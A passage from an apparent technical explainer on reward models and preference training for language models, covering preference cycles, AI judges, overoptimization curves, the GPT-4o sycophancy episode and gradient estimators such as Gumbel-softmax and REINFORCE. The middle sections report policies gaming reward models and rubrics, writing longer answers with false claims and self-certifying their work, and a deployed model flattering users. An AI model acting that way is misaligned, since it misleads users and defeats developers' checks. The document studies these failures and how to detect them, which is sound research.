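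This is the Condorcet paradox from the theory of voting. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a score can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that if people's rankings are random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of possible answers grows. This holds even when some answers tend to rank higher than others, as long as the differences in their appeal stay within fixed limits.

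The second result shows that a perfect score rarely exists, but it doesn't establish how much quality a developer loses by using an imperfect one. With only three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of opinion produce a cycle. A language model can produce a vast number of answers, so a cycle somewhere among them is likely, but a cycle among three mediocre answers does little harm if people prefer a fourth to all of them.

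One way round the problem is to train a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would prefer, without scoring either. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such a model can represent preferences that run in a circle. The goal of training is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, that policy gives each of the three replies a third of the time.

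A more common problem arises even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose ten people compare a short answer with a long one. If five strongly want the short one and five strongly want the long one, the fitted scores are equal, as they would be if nobody cared. If six want the long one, its score is higher by ln(6/4) = 0.41, and a policy that only maximizes the score will give long answers to everybody. Many developers also reduce each set of votes to a majority label before training, so a six-to-four vote is recorded only as a win for the long answer.

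Zhang, Wang and colleagues found such splits in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, even after excluding cases where people had only slight preferences. They attributed most of the disagreements they sampled to taste or unclear requests. Length was a factor in about 40%, for example when the two answers to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements sampled from one dataset and 24% from the other.

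The reward models in the study predicted almost as strong a preference when people's opinions were divided as when they were shared. One strong public model gave its favoured answer an 84% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed on a winner, and a 76% chance when most annotators had called the pair a tie. To address this, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which made it better at spotting pairs that divide people. The developer still has to decide whose preference the chatbot should follow, or whether it should ask the user.

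Some disagreements between annotators may not be about preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" means informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and something they can act on to a third. Other annotators may have no opinion and pick an answer because the task requires one. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings were of contested moral questions, and the researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

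### Replacing the human judges

Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so many developers have a language model make some of the comparisons. People write principles such as "choose the response that is more honest", and the model uses them to choose between two answers to a prompt. Developers then train a reward model on these choices with the same loss as before. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022.

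How well this works depends on what the judge has to know. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80% of 300 samples. Language models agreed with the humans at a similar rate, and at best 90% of the time. But the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so using several of them may repeat the same mistakes.

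The results were much worse when the answers concerned the lives of the people comparing them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each person compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that didn't. An AI judge with the same information predicted their clear preferences only 60% of the time, and chose the personalized answer far more often than they did. A small model trained on other people's choices in the same task reached 73%, which suggests that the human comparisons contained information the AI judge had missed.

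Labeling by both people and language models is common. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models label new pairs with the help of examples checked by people. The models' labels matched verified human labels better than those of language models working alone.

### The learned score is a formula too

A reward model computes a number from text, using billions of learned weights instead of a few handwritten terms. Like a handwritten formula, it scores some answers too high, and a policy trained to raise its score will tend to produce those answers.

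Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies to raise the score of an early reward model, allowing some to move further from the starting model than others. Human labellers liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavier training, even though the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the summaries that scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

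Measuring such a curve in detail would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. A large reward model played the part of the human judge and labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, improved a policy against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the large "gold" model. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point. The gold score followed two simple formulas:

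$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly errors in the reward model reduce the gain.

Take invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, where the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

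| Answers sampled | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and further optimization beyond it makes the answers worse. Four samples already give almost two thirds of the gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

The best-of-$n$ formula, fitted to data from up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. A bigger policy gained less from the training, but exploited the reward model to about the same extent.

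Ordinary noise explains part of this. If a score is quality plus random error, and both vary equally, then on average only half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean reflects quality. Such noise would make the gains smaller than they look, but it would not make the gold score fall, as it did. The reward model must also overrate some answers more and more as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on, or the noise must be less simple than this.

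These experiments are from 2022, and the judge was a model with faults of its own. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a much larger gold model and asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. The logarithm comes from a simple picture in which every answer's quality is an independent random draw. Comparisons then give information only about the answers in them, and the best of $m$ random draws improves only as $\sqrt{\log m}$.

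In practice, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify only about 6 more nats of divergence. In experiments over that range, the formula accounted for between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak score, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

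Written criteria have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One language model marked the answers during training, and three stronger ones checked its marks afterwards. With a weak marker, the training score rose sharply while the checkers' score levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly earned marks that all three checkers rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The marker typically gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or when it implied a claim without stating it.

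A better marker largely fixed those mistakes, but the answers still got worse in other ways. On the medical questions, the three strong judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by about 1 point, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so the model learned to write longer answers, which contained more false claims.

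All the judges in this study were language models, and the link between the weights and the longer answers is only a correlation. But the judges with and without a rubric came from the same three models, so a difference between judges can't explain why the verdict reversed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a score based partly on users' reactions contributed to harmful behaviour in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

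OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted scores at once, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

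An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this.

| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Total at 90/10 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Neither score has changed, but the flattering answer now wins. OpenAI has not published its real weights and calls its account an early assessment. The thumbs data may be only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

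In Stiennon's study, people liked the over-trained summaries less, so asking them again exposed the problem. OpenAI got no such warning when it gave the new GPT-4o to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

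In this case, the score may have captured people's immediate reactions quite accurately, but those reactions were a poor guide to whether the answer was good for them. More data of the same kind would have made the model better at flattery. This failure differs from the one in Gao's curves, where the reward model mispredicted what the judge preferred. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that with 500 million weekly users, a single default personality can't capture every preference, which is the pooling problem again.

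### Signs and remedies

The clearest sign of gaming is a training score that rises while fresh human ratings of the same answers fall. The direction of the two scores matters more than the size of the gap between them. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains, a judge that is too generous by a constant amount raises all its scores, but this can't make one set of scores rise over time while the other falls. The fresh judges should not be the people or models that supplied the training scores, since they may make the same mistakes again.

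Length is the easiest thing to measure. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, Stiennon's larger reward model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The policy trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of its advantage over imitation. Longer answers can be better, so a developer should compare answers of similar length before concluding that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. In that study, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after adjusting for length.

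A developer can detect growing agreement with the user by asking the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counting how often the model changes its position. The developer can also check for answers in which the model vouches for the quality of its own work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "self-certification", along with length and flattery, among the things that AI judges overrate.

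The simplest remedy is to stop training before human judgements of the model's output start to get worse. In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty for moving away from the starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from that point. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that would require moving further.

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly, because it trains the reward model on the strange answers it overrates. Each round requires more labelling, and the policy can then learn to exploit new errors in the reward model.

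Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest score each answer gets. Suppose three models score an odd answer at 2.0, 1.9 and −0.5, and a sound one at 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The sound answer has the higher minimum, even though the odd one has the higher average. This method works only when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from labellers who like long answers, they will all overrate length. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which such groups of models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

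For rubrics, *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each training step, so that the policy's target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this leaves the rubric's faults in place, and instead repairs the rubric before training starts. Neither method is guaranteed to supply a criterion that nobody has thought of. A stronger marker also helps. In Mahmoud's study, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to about 1 on medical questions, and from 1.7 to 0.3 on science questions.

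These remedies might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, since the users' own judgements were part of the problem. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. That rule depends on someone noticing the problem first, and in April 2025 some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

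## Why a score cannot be passed back through sampled text

To train a chatbot to earn a higher score from a reward model, a developer needs to know how the score would change if each of the chatbot's parameters changed slightly. For the imitation loss, software calculates these rates of change by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus. If an intermediate number changes twice as fast as a parameter, and the loss changes three times as fast as that number, the loss changes six times as fast as the parameter. Backpropagation multiplies such rates, working from the loss back to every parameter in a single pass. If any rate on a path from a parameter to the loss is zero, the product for that path is zero.

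### From the parameters to the score

The score of a generated answer depends on the parameters through a long chain of steps:

$$\theta \;\to\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \;\to\; y_1 \;\to\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1) \;\to\; y_2 \;\to\; \cdots \;\to\; y \;\to\; r(x, y).$$

At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The reward model can score the text only after software has sampled the last token.

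*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) represents calculations of this kind as graphs, with squares for ordinary computations and circles for random draws. The parameters affect the probabilities at every position, so many paths lead from them to the score. But every path goes through at least one random draw, and the paper calls such a path "blocked".

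### A derivative of zero

To see what happens when a reply is sampled, suppose a bank's model has one parameter, $\theta$, and two possible replies, one beginning with "Sorry" and the other with "Unfortunately". The "Sorry" reply scores 1.0 and the other scores 0.2. The probability of "Sorry" is $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, so $p$ is 0.6 when $\theta = 0.405$. To sample a reply, software picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes "Sorry" if $u$ is less than $p$ and "Unfortunately" otherwise.

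With $u$ fixed at 0.35, raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises the probability from 0.6000 to 0.6024. Since 0.35 is still below the probability, the reply and its score don't change, and the derivative of the score is zero. The same is true for every other value of $u$ except $u = p$. There, the slightest change in $\theta$ can switch the word and move the score by 0.8, so the derivative doesn't exist.

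Yet $\theta$ clearly matters. Over many replies, the average score is $0.2 + 0.8p$, and its derivative is $0.8\,p(1-p) = 0.192$. Raising $\theta$ by 0.01 switches the word whenever $u$ falls between 0.6000 and 0.6024, which happens in 0.24% of draws. Each switch gains 0.8, so the average gain is 0.00192, just as the derivative predicts. The parameter's whole effect on the average comes from these rare switches, and the derivative for a single draw misses all of them:

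$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_u[r] = 0.192, \qquad \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{dr}{d\theta}\right] = 0.$$

Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the derivative for each sample is zero and so is their average. Schulman and colleagues state that, in general, swapping the derivative and the average is valid only if the score changes continuously with the parameter for every fixed random draw. That condition fails here because the score changes in a step.

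A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but software can sample from it in much the same way. The Gumbel-max trick adds an independent random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Software can also store the random numbers and reuse them, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does to see how a text would have turned out if the model's input had been different.

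Suppose a reply begins "I am" and the model is choosing among three words:

| | "sorry" | "afraid" | "unable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Random number | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Sum | −0.49 | −0.10 | −1.91 |

"Afraid" has the largest sum, so it is chosen. With these random numbers, "sorry" would have to gain 0.39 on "afraid" to change the choice, and any smaller adjustment leaves the text unchanged.

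Sampled text blocks the derivative because tokens are separate units, with nothing halfway between "sorry" and "afraid" for a small change to reach. Randomness alone would not block it. As Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, a draw from a normal distribution is its mean plus scaled noise, so raising the mean by 0.01 raises the draw by 0.01, and the derivative is 1. A model that always picks its most probable token uses no randomness, but its derivative is still zero almost everywhere.

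### Why imitation avoids the problem

In imitation, the demonstration supplies the word. If it begins with "Sorry", the loss is $-\ln p$ and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-(1-p) = -0.4$, so training raises $\theta$. The demonstrator chose that word before training, so the choice doesn't depend on the model's parameters. At later positions the model's input is the demonstrator's earlier words, so the loss can be calculated without sampling. Training a reward model doesn't require sampling either, because both answers in each comparison are already written.

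A reward model is itself a neural network, and it is natural to hope that this solves the problem. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, observe that most reward models are differentiable. A reward model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents it, and backpropagation can compute how the score would change if those numbers moved a little. For one token with embedding $e$, drawn using logits $\ell$, the chain rule gives

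$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial e} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial e}{\partial \ell}}_{0} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}.$$

The reward model supplies the left factor and the language model supplies the right one. The middle factor is zero because a small change in the logits doesn't change the sampled token or its embedding. When the score comes from a person or a program that runs tests, even the left factor is missing.

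### The average score is still smooth

The quantity that training is meant to raise is the average score over all possible answers to a prompt:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Each answer's score is a constant, and the answer's probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the average score also changes smoothly. The average score therefore has a gradient, and ordinary calculus gives a formula for it.

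The difficulty is the number of terms. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, note that the exact gradient requires a separate evaluation for every possible outcome. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and scoring an answer takes a millisecond. One-token answers would take 50 seconds to score. There are 2.5 billion two-token answers, which would take 29 days. For 100 tokens there are

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

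possible texts. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are far too numerous to score.

Sampling therefore rules out the quick method of scoring one answer and sending the result back through the steps that produced it. A developer can instead estimate the sum from a modest number of scored samples, as reinforcement-learning methods such as REINFORCE and PPO do. Another option is to replace the random draw with a smooth approximation during training. This allows backpropagation but introduces some error into the gradient.

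### Using a mixture of words

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early attempt to pass a training signal back through generated text. At each step, the model's input was a weighted mix of the few words it had scored highest at the previous step. The weights varied smoothly with the parameters, so backpropagation could run through the whole text. However, the training did not score the finished text.

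The Gumbel-softmax method, which Jang and colleagues and another group published independently in 2016, keeps the randomness. It uses the same sums as the Gumbel-max trick, but instead of choosing the largest one it gives every token a share:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the random number for token $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. With the random numbers from the example above, the shares are:

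| Temperature | "sorry" | "afraid" | "unable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 0% |

To generate a whole answer, software averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their shares, and gives the model this blend as its next input. It repeats this for every position, passes the sequence of blends to the reward model, and backpropagates from the score. Every operation is smooth, so the gradient reaches the parameters.

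But this is the wrong gradient, because it is for the score of a text whose third word is a blend of 54% "afraid" and 37% "sorry", while users will read text made of whole words. The reward model was also not trained on such blends, so its score for one may mean little.

Lowering the temperature brings the blends closer to real words but makes the gradient erratic. A token's share changes with its logit at a rate of $\tilde y_i(1-\tilde y_i)/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.01, that rate is 25 when two tokens each have half the blend and nearly zero in a draw like the one above, so getting a reliable average takes many samples. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, though never to zero.

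Gumbel-softmax worked well on small problems. In one test, a model had to complete the bottom half of a handwritten digit using 20 internal variables, each with ten possible values. The model reached a loss of 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, compared with 73.1 with a method that estimates the gradient from scored samples.

A language model's vocabulary is much harder to handle than ten options. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) divided the logits by a temperature and then added Gumbel noise in the internal reasoning steps of a chess-playing model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model's top choice won almost every time, so there was hardly any variation to learn from. At 8, the noise from so many tokens overwhelmed the model's preferences and the output became incoherent. The final setup used a temperature of 4 and kept only the 20 most likely tokens.

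Blends also take a lot of memory. An ordinary 100-token sample is 100 integers, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, the shares for 100 blended tokens are 5 million numbers. Backpropagation also requires storing the intermediate results from every generation step and from the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boullé, 2025) gives memory as one reason to estimate the gradient from scored samples instead. The other reason is that Gumbel-softmax requires a differentiable score.

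Requiring a differentiable score is a serious restriction, because no program can check a blend of answers against a key. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) let models reason in blended tokens on problems with known answers, but still had to train on the result with reinforcement learning. Single-attempt accuracy was only 0.13 percentage points higher than with similar training on ordinary tokens.

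### Keeping real words

The straight-through method avoids showing the reward model any blends. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. Software uses a real token when it computes the score, but calculates the gradient as though it had used a blend. In code, this takes one line:

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} + \tilde y - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y).$$

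Here $y_{\text{hard}}$ is the chosen token, $\tilde y$ is the blend, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (for "stop gradient") marks a value that backpropagation treats as a constant. In the forward pass, the two copies of the blend cancel, so the reward model receives exactly "afraid". In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the unmarked copy.

This removes the strange inputs but leaves an error in the gradient. For the bank's two replies, let $x = 1$ stand for "Sorry" and $x = 0$ for "Unfortunately". Values in between never occur in real text, but suppose the reward model would score them as $r(x) = 0.2 + 0.8x^2$. In its simplest form, the straight-through method uses the slope of this curve at whichever word the software draws. The slope is 1.6 at "Sorry" and 0 at "Unfortunately", so its average is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.96. The true difference between the two scores is 0.8. The estimated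 gradient is therefore 0.230 instead of 0.192, and drawing more samples will not correct it.

If the score rose in a straight line between the two words, the estimate would be exact. If the score sloped downward near both words but climbed steeply in the middle, the estimate would have the wrong sign, and training would make the worse reply more common. Training a reward model does not control these slopes, because the model is trained only on real words. The 2013 paper calls the method "clearly a biased estimator" and says that the sign is guaranteed to be right only with a single layer of neurons.

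Wang and Bui describe the straight-through method as a first-order approximation because it predicts the scores of other words from the slope at one word. A newer method, ReinMax, corresponds to averaging the slopes at both words. In the bank example this gives (1.6 + 0)/2 = 0.8, which is exactly right. However, ReinMax's estimates are noisier. In a small test model, their standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. Wang and Bui propose ways to reduce the noise, but these bring back some of the bias.

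They also measured the bias directly by comparing the direction of the exact gradient for a small model with that of the average of 1,024 estimates. A developer could run a similar check on a single word of a real reply by keeping the rest of the text fixed, choosing 20 plausible words for that position, and scoring all 20 versions. This gives the exact gradient for the choice among those words. If the straight-through estimate often points in the opposite direction, it is unlikely to be reliable for a whole answer.

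### Can this replace reinforcement learning?

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) tested these methods against PPO and REINFORCE on a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, in at most 64 tokens. The reward model was a copy of the language model with an added classifier, trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. Nel trained the language model with each method for 250 steps, then scored its continuations of 25,000 new reviews.

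| Training method | Test score | Reported spread of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.510 | – |
| Gumbel-softmax with blends | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |

The straight-through version had the highest score by a wide margin. With blends alone, the gradients sometimes exploded and the result was worse than REINFORCE. To save memory, Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each step and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Training took about two hours, compared with one for REINFORCE and one and a half for PPO.

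Nel reports that the gradient variance was over 14 times lower than for REINFORCE. The figures used are standard deviations, so the ratio of variances would be closer to 200. Either ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gradients, because an estimator that produces smaller gradients usually varies less in absolute terms.

The comparison is also uneven, because the straight-through model ended with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from its starting point, while the REINFORCE model hardly moved. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have been too low for REINFORCE. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, moving further from the starting point could raise the learned score while the true quality fell. The GRADE test can't rule this out, because the same classifier supplied both the training and test scores, and Nel reports no ratings from people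 or a separate judge.

Sentiment is probably a favourable case too, because each word of praise tends to add a little to the score whatever the other words are. This is close to the linear case, where the straight-through gradient is accurate. Advice is different, since changing "take" to "don't take" can reverse the value of a whole page. The experiment is good evidence that a useful gradient can pass through 64 sampled tokens in a fairly large model, but it provides little evidence on whether the same method could teach helpfulness in answers of a thousand tokens.

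In practice, the reward model must also use the same vocabulary as the language model, which excludes most reward models that a developer might download. The score can't come from people or from a program that needs real text.

Speech synthesis meets these conditions more easily. In *CosyVoice 3* (2025), a language model writes tokens that represent short pieces of sound, and other models turn them into audio. A reward model predicts the words directly from the sound tokens, so clear speech scores higher. The language model is trained on this score by backpropagation through Gumbel-softmax, without a reinforcement-learning loop. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) adds scores for emotion and sound quality, and *HPRO* (2026) uses the straight-through version to train emotional speech. The system starts with the text to be spoken, so the clarity score is much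 closer to an answer key than a score for good advice would be.

### Images, and text written by diffusion

Training is much easier when outputs are continuous, as they are in image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A pixel's brightness can move from 0.50 to 0.51, so with the same starting noise, a small change in the parameters produces a slightly different picture with a slightly different score.

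Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion by backpropagating from the score through the sampling steps and into the parameters. On a score for how attractive a picture is, their approach was more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method. They argue that reinforcement learning discards information when a score has a usable gradient.

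The direct route had its own problems. Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps could make the gradient explode, and using only the last step gave the best results for a given amount of computing. The models also learned to exploit the score. Their pictures improved at first, but eventually they produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. A better gradient raises the score faster, even where a higher score doesn't mean a better picture. Work on the approach continues, for example in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026), which covers a related family of image generators.

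Some language models also use diffusion. They typically start with a row of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time, in any order. Each blank still receives a whole token, so the derivative is again zero. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) used Gumbel-softmax to get around this when training models to design DNA and proteins. The approximation is far more manageable for DNA than for English because DNA has only four letters.

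For text, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, found the same dilemma as in ordinary language models. Blends make the reward model unreliable, while the straight-through method computes the score at one point and applies the gradient at another. Their compromise gives the reward model a mixture of the blend and the real token, and the real token's share is

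$$w = \frac{H}{\log K},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03. With 50,000 tokens, $w$ is about 0.1, so the input is mostly blend. As the model becomes less certain, the real token counts for more.

Tejaswi and colleagues use the resulting gradient to adjust the token probabilities while the model writes, then train the model to imitate the improved answers. The score therefore does not have to pass back through the sampling step to reach the parameters. They report a 70% relative improvement over a widely used reinforcement-learning method for diffusion language models.

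*∇-Reasoner* also applies the gradient to the answer instead of the parameters, but in an ordinary language model. It adjusts the logits of a draft with a straight-through gradient and samples a new next token. If the token has changed, the model writes a new continuation, and the software scores the resulting text and keeps the change only if the score is higher. A misleading gradient therefore mostly wastes computing time. Wang, Cai and colleagues report that accuracy on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose by more than 20%.

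A language model could also work with continuous numbers during generation, as an image model does. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) explores this approach. Such a model still has to turn its numbers into words at the end, so a score from a checker that reads only finished text could not be passed back through that last step.

To estimate the gradient from scored samples, a developer needs the probability of each sampled answer. A language model that writes one token at a time can compute this in a single pass. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that fills in blanks would have to add up the probabilities of every order in which it could have written the answer, which is impractical.

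## Estimating the gradient from scored samples

The gradient of the average score is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to score. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) shows how to turn such a sum into an average, which a developer can estimate from a modest number of samples. Williams called the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE, and every method in this section builds on it.

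### From a sum to an average

The derivation takes five lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \\
&= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
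&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the score of a given answer doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The third multiplies and divides by the answer's probability. The fourth uses the log-derivative identity, which says that the derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$. In the last line, a sum weighted by the model's own probabilities becomes an average over answers that the model samples. To estimate it, a developer samples $N$ answers, scores each one and computes

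$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The score only multiplies the gradient of a finished text's log-probability, so nobody has to differentiate the score. Software computes that gradient by backpropagation, just as it does for a demonstration.

The judge therefore only has to supply a number. The judge can be a person, a program that runs tests, or a reward model whose vocabulary differs from the language model's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, uses a large open model to score each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, then rescales the scores for training, so a 4 becomes 0.75.

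### Three replies to one customer

Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and a bank's model has only three possible replies, each with its own logit.

| Reply | Probability | Score | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait until Monday" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |
| "Call this number now" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| "Send us a letter" | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 |

The average score is 0.3. The exact gradient for each reply's logit is the reply's probability times the difference between its score and that average, so for "call" it is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. A step of size 1 along the gradient would raise the probability of "call" from 30% to 37%.

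With a realistic number of possible answers, nobody could calculate this directly, so the developer estimates it from samples. The gradient of a sampled reply's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the reply's probability. With respect to any other reply's logit, it is the negative of that other reply's probability. For "call", this gives (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). Multiplying each sampled reply's gradient by its score gives the estimates in the third column below. The estimates in the last column are calculated the same way, after subtracting 0.3 from every score.

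| Reply sampled | How often | Estimate from the score | Estimate from the score minus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 50% | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.15, 0.09, 0.06) |
| "Call" | 30% | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.35, 0.49, −0.14) |
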